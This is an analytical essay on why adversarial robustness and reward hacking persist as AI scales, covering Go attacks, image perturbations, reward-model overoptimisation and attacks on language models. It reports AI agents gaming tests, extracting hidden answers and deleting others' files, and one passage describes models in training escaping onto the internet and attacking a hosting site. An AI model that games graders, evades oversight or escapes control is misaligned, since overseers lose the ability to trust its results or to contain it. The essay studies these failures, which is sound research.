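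Scores on filtered tests can also understate a model's ability. Filtering out every question that models answer correctly leaves behind the questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and models can answer 80% of the others, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones from every 100 submissions, so about 21% of the test is faulty. Something similar may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam. The paper introducing it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), cites an analysis in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. A perfect model might therefore score well below 100%.

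Someone could also repeat the filtering with today's best model and produce a new exam on which that model scored close to zero. This would work with any model that made some mistakes, so the low score would be weak evidence of the model's ability. The effort required to write the exam would be more informative. An expert has to write ten questions for each one that passes the filter if the model can answer 90% of them, and a hundred if it can answer 99%. The Go attackers searched much more efficiently, because they could learn from every game they played.

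### Worst-case demands that people have met

Computer scientists have fully met worst-case demands in some areas, and their successes help to show what is missing elsewhere.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that neither side can force a win from the start. Their program can guarantee at least a draw against any opponent, including one who knows everything about it. The proof combined a search from the opening position with a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces.

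Chess endgame tables give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, apart from those where castling is still possible. A program builds them backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player who has been mated.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
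4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

The third step covers every possible reply, so an adversary has nothing left to search for.

Programs that seem excellent in ordinary play can be far from perfect play. In the board game awari, researchers used a database of perfect play to check two programs that people had considered almost perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

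Proof checkers meet a different kind of worst-case demand. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from fixed rules, however hard the author tries to hide a mistake. An error can get through only if the checker has a bug or the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. AI systems can therefore search freely for proofs without anyone having to trust them, as one did in settling the invariant subspace problem.

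Researchers can also certify some neural networks against small changes to their inputs. One method replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of possible results. If a network calculates 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the result must be between 0.6 and 1.1. If a positive result means "cat", no change within those limits can alter the label. The calculated ranges tend to become too wide in large networks because the method doesn't track how values are related. For example, it puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. The method can therefore fail to certify a network that is safe.

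All of these cases have an exact specification, and either an exhaustive check or a proof covers every allowed input. Photographs don't have such a specification, because nobody can write down a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Certification avoids this problem by assuming that every image within a small distance of a picture has the same label as that picture.

Go has an exact specification, but the full board has far too many arrangements to check. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that people have rigorously solved the 5 by 5 board but not the 6 by 6 one. The 6 by 6 board has 11 more points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so it has 3^11, or 177,147, times as many arrangements. The full board has around 10^172. No program is known to be robust on the full board, even though the 5 by 5 game has a complete worst-case solution.

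These successes show that some worst-case demands can be met. They don't show that scaling can meet them, because the guarantee in checkers came from a method that needed powerful computers but didn't involve training a larger network.

### Easy and hard tasks, with and without an adversary

The table below sorts the main cases by whether people find the task easy and whether an adversary can search for failures. A task is "easy" if people can do it with little or no training.

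| | No adaptive adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Sorting small photographs: 99.50%. Working out what a pronoun refers to: above 90%. | Sorting the same photographs after pixel attacks: 73.71%. Saving a ring of stones in Go: attackers still beat every defence tested. |
| **Hard for people** | Playing Go against ordinary opponents: superhuman. Competition mathematics: gold-medal scores. Humanity's Last Exam: from 8% or less to 55.5%. | Playing a whole game of Go against trained attackers: unsolved. Checkers, small chess endgames and 5 by 5 Go: solved by exhaustive methods. |

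Go under attack appears twice because the task can be defined as winning a whole game, which is hard, or as avoiding the decisive blunder, which is easy. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell novices how to defend against the cyclic attack.

If difficulty explained which gaps closed, AI should do well on the easy tasks in the top row and badly on the hard ones in the bottom row. If the adversary explained it, AI should do well in the left column, where there is no adversary, and badly in the right column, where there is one. Both explanations predict success on easy tasks without an adversary and trouble on hard tasks with one, so results in those two cells don't favor either one.

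The other two cells support the thesis. AI has become very good at many hard tasks without an adversary, but easy tasks with an adversary have remained unsolved for years. Task difficulty alone does not easily explain this, particularly for small photographs, where the same pictures are used with and without an adversary.

Some cases don't fit the worst-case explanation so well. Models have made slower progress on designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, which involve no adversary but have answers that are hard to check. Language models have also recently become much better at ignoring instructions hidden in web pages, which is an adversarial task but easy for a person. However, that improvement came from training against such attacks, not from ordinary scaling.

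An adversary makes any task harder for an AI system, which has to be right on a whole neighbourhood of inputs and not just on one, so the two columns never contain quite the same task. But if "hard" means whatever AI systems fail at, we can attribute any failure to difficulty only after seeing it. Using people as the standard avoids this circularity, because their performance doesn't depend on which systems happen to fail.

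Human players are also an imperfect standard, because nobody can search them for weaknesses as thoroughly as the Go attackers searched KataGo. The attackers trained against a frozen copy that did not tire or learn, and they could query it for its next move at any point. We don't know how many equally simple blunders such a search would find in a professional.

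## Reward hacking as optimisation pressure without an attacker

If search keeps robustness low, failures should also persist where nobody is attacking and training itself does the searching. Reinforcement learning can find any scoring mistake that makes a bad answer look good. The model then earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

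The best-studied case is the training of chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This takes much less human labour than having people judge every answer, but the chatbot is learning from an imperfect copy of human judgement.

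### How selection finds a grader's mistakes

When a grader is less reliable than a proof checker, more attempts also mean more chances for a bad answer to get a high score. Suppose a grader is 99.9% accurate on typical answers, but the one in 1,000 it gets wrong is a bad answer that it scores higher than any good one. If a program generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that it keeps a bad one.

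Milder errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a grader whose score is the true quality of an answer plus independent random noise. If both have a normal distribution with mean zero, an answer with score s has an expected true quality of

s × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of quality and W the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Selecting harder still improves the answers, though by less than the scores suggest.

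True quality can fall while the score rises only if the grader becomes less accurate on the answers that selection favours. This can happen when those answers are unlike the ones it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

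They then optimised a language model against the small graders in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one the small grader scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the small grader scores highly.

The amount of optimisation was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward was close to

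d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, a describes the early gains and b describes the growing damage from the grader's mistakes. Both depend on the grader and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for selections from up to 60,000.

For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where the true reward is a²/(4b) = 0.8. This peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

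| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The small grader's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would not notice the peak. But the decline is slow, and it takes 24 million answers to lose all the benefit.

Results for individual questions are more erratic than the averages. One question was about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the small grader gave its highest score to a sponge. Its top answer among 100 was a tornado, which the large grader scored far lower than the sponge. Its top answer among 30,000 was a pothole, which the large grader scored higher than the sponge.

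Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did for the same improvement. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the small grader's score instead of d, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Larger graders

Larger reward models produced higher peaks. As the number of parameters grew, the coefficient b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of that number. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed, so the improvement came from the smaller b, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

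A moderate fall in b can greatly increase the amount of search a reward model withstands. In the example above, halving b to 0.1 doubles the peak reward to 1.6 and moves the peak from the best of 147 answers to the best of 24 million. The larger reward models withstood more search even though none had adversarial training, which is evidence against premise 3, that the effort needed to find failures rises slowly or not at all with scale.

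More capable language models did not exploit the grader sooner, either. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, but true reward peaked at almost the same d for the model with 6 billion parameters as for the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between apparent and true reward was about the same. They also warned that their formulas might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate a grader, which theirs could not.

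Extra human judgements help more slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward. The peak reward grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, repeating the gain from the 500-fold increase they tested would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times their largest dataset. A plain logarithm fits the results for their smallest model almost as well, and under it the same gain would take 150 million comparisons, still 500 times their largest dataset.

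In a harsher test, larger reward models were not consistently harder to fool. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin attacked three reward models from the same series, trained on 26 million comparisons. They took answers that the models had correctly ranked below a better one and edited them for up to 512 rounds to try to make them score higher than it. The table gives the share of answers for which this worked.

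| Type of edit | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Word swaps guided by the gradient | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by another model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

The middle model was the most robust against all three attacks. In a separate test, inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good answer raised its score 0.46% of the time for the smallest model, 0.56% for the middle one and 2.01% for the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differed in base model as well as size.

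These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. Best-of-n selection chooses among answers that a language model would plausibly write, whereas Tamber and colleagues could turn an answer into near gibberish. Scale may help much more against a search that stays close to ordinary text than against an unrestricted one.

Adversarial training helped against both kinds of search. In a 3-billion-parameter reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained themselves, it cut the success rate of random edits from 93.3% to 62.7% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, though plausible word swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Tamber and colleagues also used larger adversarially trained reward models to train a chatbot. A separate AI judge preferred this chatbot's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and those of a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model in 42.6%, a small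 but statistically significant difference.

### How often current models cheat

For coding agents, the grader is often a set of automatic tests, which an agent can pass by tampering with the tests or finding the expected answers. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

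The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. Its 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

Cheating seems to be especially common on hard tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found it in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks.

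The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. An automated monitor checked the record of each run for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

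In December 2026, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which agents built on each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

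The table shows results from both tests, with the AISI percentages as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
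| AISI, cybersecurity | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

The two sets of figures can't be combined into one trend, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Earlier comparisons also had conflicting results. Rogero describes two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. Rogero also describes a third study, in which more capable models cheated less.

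The newest results contradict the simple prediction that failures persist wherever the training process itself searches for them. OpenAI's models of November 2026 cheat in about one run in a hundred on Gray Swan's test, and the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. If optimisation pressure alone determined how much models cheat, the latest models should be among the worst. The large differences between developers fit AISI's conclusion that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, not just on their capability.

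However, a low cheating rate may mean that models have become less likely to exploit graders' remaining mistakes, rather than that graders have become robust. The rate is also an average over a fixed set of scenarios, so it may not hold on harder tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models and found that some that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution.

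Better graders help too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that, in the same tests, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success. That implies the cheating rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

Low rates could also mean that models have learned to evade detection. METR said in June that, for this reason, it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown considerable awareness of being in a test. Gray Swan's figures don't show that models have learned to evade detection, but the figures alone can't rule it out.

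### Refreshing the grader

Some researchers reply that a grader only has to be right about the answers the current model produces, not robust in the worst case. When the model starts to exploit one of the grader's mistakes, the bad answers appear among those that people judge, and these judgements correct the grader. Every grader would still fail against unlimited search, but developers decide how much search to do before the next correction.

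Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new grader before each one. If a and b stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Refreshing the grader therefore adds b·d·log k. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, a single grader gives a peak reward of 0.74 at a distance of about 7.4. Ten rounds over the same distance give 2.44, more than three times as much.

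The formula is too optimistic to hold indefinitely, because it implies that ten rounds, each taken to its own peak, would give ten times the reward of one, and a hundred rounds a hundred times. Gao and colleagues did not test it and expected it to break down when the rounds became very short. It also leaves losses from ordinary noise in the grader's scores unchanged.

How many rounds of correction developers need depends on how much a grader learns from each one. If one example of an overlong answer teaches it to stop rewarding padding in general, a few rounds may be enough. But developers could need an impractical number if the grader requires a separate example for every variation, as KataGo seemed to with rings of stones. Larger language models learned more from each example of an attack, which is encouraging. However, teaching a model to do things no person can may require much more reinforcement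 learning, and human judgements are slow to collect.

Too much optimisation against a limited set of judgements can evidently do harm even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these algorithms' results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

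The reply is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. A chatbot that pads its answers annoys customers, so its developer has good reason to notice and can return to an earlier version. The developer can also stop training, so protection against a limited search can be enough. With an outside attacker, the developer can't stop the search or undo the damage.

It is weaker where people notice the exploit late. Rogero describes how OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash revealed it in July 2026. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon after they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Each correction blocked the known exploit, but training had already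 rewarded the models for looking for exploits.

Refreshing also assumes that people can recognise a bad result. In an early experiment, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which looked like success to the person judging. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced this behaviour.

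## Other explanations for why robustness stayed open

Task difficulty is the most obvious alternative to the worst-case explanation, but there are at least five others. Critics may have judged robustness by a stricter standard than other abilities. Researchers may never have defined success clearly enough to make progress. Developers may have spent too little on it. Networks may rely on the wrong patterns in their data. Attackers may have improved as fast as defenders. All five are partly true, so the test is whether they predict anything that the worst-case explanation doesn't.

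### Unequal standards

The robustness gap may have stayed open only because people demanded near-perfection. Critics stopped treating pronoun resolution as a lasting weakness once models came close to human scores, but a chatbot that resists 99% of attacks still counts as insecure. Many closed gaps would certainly reopen under the same demand, since GPT-4 still got one in eight questions wrong on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution.

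If this explanation is right, people should fail robustness tests too. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues thought people would not, and called the difference between humans and machines "astonishingly large". They noted one exception, an experiment in which people had very little time to look.

In that experiment, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) searched for changes that fooled ten image classifiers at once. They first added a layer that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, a visible amount and four times RobustBench's limit for small photographs. Then 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

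In the cat and dog test, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones. Lower picture quality doesn't fully explain this, because average accuracy on the altered pictures was also lower than on control pictures, which had the same changes turned upside down. When a picture showed neither option, such as an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the classifiers, people chose the attacker's label more often than chance.

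People with unlimited time generally still saw the right object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The brain's many feedback connections, which these classifiers lack, may make people more robust when there is time to use them. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other attacks, and attacks designed on classifiers may not carry over to people.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes. In one test, people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered to push classifiers towards a different wrong label, and had to say which looked more like one of those labels, such as "cat". With changes of at most 2 steps, they chose the version altered towards that label 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used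 to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but tiny, and they made few mistakes when asked to name the object, even with changes of 16 steps.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, where they designed the changes with adversarially trained classifiers. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine categories. With the largest changes, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect.

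If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this measure, the largest of these changes had a length of 30, about five times the longest change that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. To be affected as much as the adversarially trained classifiers were, people needed changes about twice as large.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much people and machines have in common. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) reports that altering faces to look like another species changed both neural activity in monkeys and people's judgements. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict which label a machine will give an adversarial image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance after controlling for details such as which labels people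 could choose from.

All of these experiments may understate human vulnerability. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a brain, so researchers attack a classifier and hope the result also works on people. The attack became much stronger when Gaziv and colleagues used a better stand-in for the brain, and an even better one might strengthen it further.

However, people also decide what the right answer is. If a change to a picture of a cat makes everyone see a dog, the picture may no longer count as a cat, so it is almost impossible to show that people with unlimited time are wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports this problem even within the usual limits, where changes of 8 steps that fooled a model quite often affected people in similar ways.

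Unequal standards still can't explain the results on images. Under attack, the best classifier of small photographs is far less accurate than people, even when invalid pictures count against the people, and ordinary classifiers score zero. Unequal standards are a more plausible explanation for language models, because people fall for fraudulent emails too. A fair test would give office workers and AI agents the same planted instructions and compare how often each group obeys.

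It also makes sense to hold AI to a stricter standard because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas a trick that fools one employee may fail on the next.

### Unclear goals

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the lack of agreement on what would count as a solution has become a serious obstacle to progress on robustness as research has moved from image classifiers to language models. The 2026 version of their paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

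An attack on an image classifier has the clear aim of producing a wrong label and a clear limit on how much the attacker may change. A jailbreak has no such aim or limit, because "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker can write anything. Even the requirement that a model never produce harmful text is unclear, because an attacker could ask it to repeat harmful text, which would reveal no interesting weakness.

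Measuring success is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model as a judge, and some judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it would be useless to an attacker. The judge may also be open to attack. If a defence filters answers with a similar judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful answers that the scoring judge misses.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for language models. He accepted that text might be easier to defend, since it has far fewer dimensions than an image. He worried that someone might solve the problem without anyone being able to confirm it.

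Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, partly because a chatbot should never explain how to make explosives, whereas a classifier must label some pictures guacamole, just not pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define or test what the model must never do.

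Unclear goals can't be the original reason that robustness stayed open, because small pixel changes and Go both have exact definitions of success and neither problem is solved. Rando and colleagues call pixel changes a "toy" problem and acknowledge that it remains largely unsolved. Defences for language models have recently improved faster, even though the goals there are much less clearly defined. If unclear goals were the main obstacle, robustness should have improved fastest where the goal is clearest.

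Unclear goals may still slow progress. OpenAI could use reinforcement learning to train GPT-Red because a program can check whether a prompt injection worked, for example whether an agent leaked some simulated data. It is much harder to check whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted prompt injections much better than jailbreaks, as one would expect if clear goals help, but GPT-Red had also had less training on jailbreaks.

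The paper's evidence that people find better attacks than automatic methods do dates from 2024 and is now out of date, since GPT-Red has beaten human testers by a wide margin. Its doubts about measurement are still reasonable. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think this mostly reflects better average-case performance and that worst-case security has barely improved. So even the main proponents of this explanation accept much of the worst-case explanation.

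### Too little investment

Robustness could have been neglected despite the more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, because the number of papers is a poor measure of investment. Most of this work used small networks, and many of the proposed defences failed as soon as someone attacked them properly. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took a few hundred times as much compute as the largest adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 in 2024.

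AI companies have only recently begun to spend heavily on robustness. OpenAI did so with GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 was then much harder to attack than earlier models. The cost of breaking flagship models also varies more than a hundredfold between companies, which suggests that work on defences matters a great deal.

If low investment is the explanation, robustness should improve wherever developers spend heavily on it. So far this seems true of language models. The returns for image classifiers look much worse, because matching people on CIFAR-10 would take vastly more compute than the largest run so far. More spending could still help by funding better methods, but scaling up the current ones would not be enough.

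A lack of investment also does not explain why robustness needed dedicated funding. Ordinary scaling and better general methods improved language models' handling of pronouns and CLIP's performance on ImageNet-A as a side effect, but did little against small pixel changes. The worst-case explanation accounts for that difference.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks are good at learning any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a tiny change to the input.

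Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

which means that the feature tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging allowed change d:

E[min over allowed changes d of y × f(x + d)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. For example, suppose every cat picture had a faint texture that raised certain pixel values by 2 steps, and every dog picture had one that lowered the same values by 2. A network could detect the texture by averaging over thousands of pixels, though no person would notice it. An attacker who could change each value by 4 steps could turn +2 into −2 and give any cat picture the dog texture.

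To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures with labels that looked wrong:

1. They took a training picture from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and picked a target class at random, such as cat.
2. They altered the picture very slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
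4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny changes. Those changes evidently contained real information about what cats and dogs look like.

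In a harsher version, the new label depended on the old one, so all dogs might be relabeled as cats. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to give the wrong answer nearly every time. The new network was still 43.7% accurate. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% accuracy in the first and 33.4% in the harsher one.

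Shared features also explain why an attack built for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures from the harsher version. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

Later work has complicated this account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ways of learning on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. When a network learned from labels, pictures containing only non-robust features gave 64.5% of its normal accuracy. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different views of the same picture without using labels, gave only 7.4%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning, not generally useful features.

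Crawford and colleagues found that some attacks don't use features that different networks share. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether each successful attack on the original also changed the copies' answers. An attack that did had probably altered a feature that all the networks had learned, while one that didn't had found a flaw specific to the original network. When the attacker could change pixel values by only 1 step, about 64% of successful attacks had little effect on the copies. At 8 steps, the share was 0.2%.

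Adversarial training helped against both types of attack. It raised the average change needed to alter the shared features from about 3 steps to about 13, and it gave some protection against attacks on blind spots.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that non-robust features may also be less alien than they seem, because many are small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Another possible cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this idea in toy models and a standard image classifier and concluded that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025)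 also attributes vulnerability to this overlap.

This research mostly explains how the worst-case account could work. Ordinary training rewards any feature that lowers average error, so larger networks and more data don't push a model to drop fragile ones. The research also makes its own prediction that removing fragile features from the training pictures should let ordinary training produce a robust network.

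Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset meant to exclude fragile features and reported that a network trained on it had good robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network was 42.2% accurate against changes of up to 3 steps but only 2.0% accurate against changes of up to 8, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues think the network relearned fragile features because robust features are partly made of them. Cleaning the data has therefore not replaced adversarial training.

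Fragile features also can't explain every case. In Go, the stones are in plain view, and KataGo seems to lose because it lacks a concept.

### Attackers that improve too

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the defender, so it can stay the same while defences improve greatly. Suppose the odds of a successful attack equal the attacker's strength divided by the defender's. If both strengths are 1, attacks succeed half the time. If both rise to 10, attacks still succeed half the time, but an attacker of strength 1 would now succeed only once in 11 attempts.

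*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that a language model's success as an attacker depends largely on how capable it is relative to its target. GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from its best model at the time, fits this pattern.

If attackers have kept pace in this way, old attacks should fail against new systems. They often do, as with GPT-5.6 and the defended versions of KataGo.

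Robustness should also improve quickly if the attack stays the same, but on small photographs it has not. RobustBench has used the same standard set of attacks since 2020, and its best score has risen by only about eight points in that time. Ordinary training has done even worse, since CLIP still scores zero against small pixel changes.

In Go, attackers kept winning because they could train against each new defence, not because they had become good at the game. An attacker needs to adapt to the defence, but not necessarily to become more capable in general.

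Improvements in attackers therefore matter most for language models, where the attacker is often a language model too. Reporting the work factor alongside the success rate helps show progress that the success rate misses. For example, experts at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every leading system they tested by December 2025, but some models took them hours instead of minutes.

### Which explanations are real alternatives

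Unequal standards or unclear goals, if either were the correct explanation, would replace the worst-case one. If people did as badly as models on the same tests, there would be no gap to explain. If unclear goals were the obstacle, models should have become robust once the goal was precise, even with an adversary searching for failures. The evidence from image classifiers counts strongly against both as general explanations, though both may matter for language models.

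Low investment could replace the worst-case explanation only if equal effort would have closed the robustness gap as easily as the others. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 makes that unlikely. It is much more plausible that low investment made a hard problem last longer, which is compatible with the worst-case explanation.

Fragile features and improving attackers are also compatible with the worst-case explanation, because both do harm when someone searches for inputs that make the model fail. A faint but reliable texture makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary photographs, and it becomes a weakness only when someone looks for a way to reverse it. Likewise, a more capable attacker is more dangerous only if it can choose the inputs.
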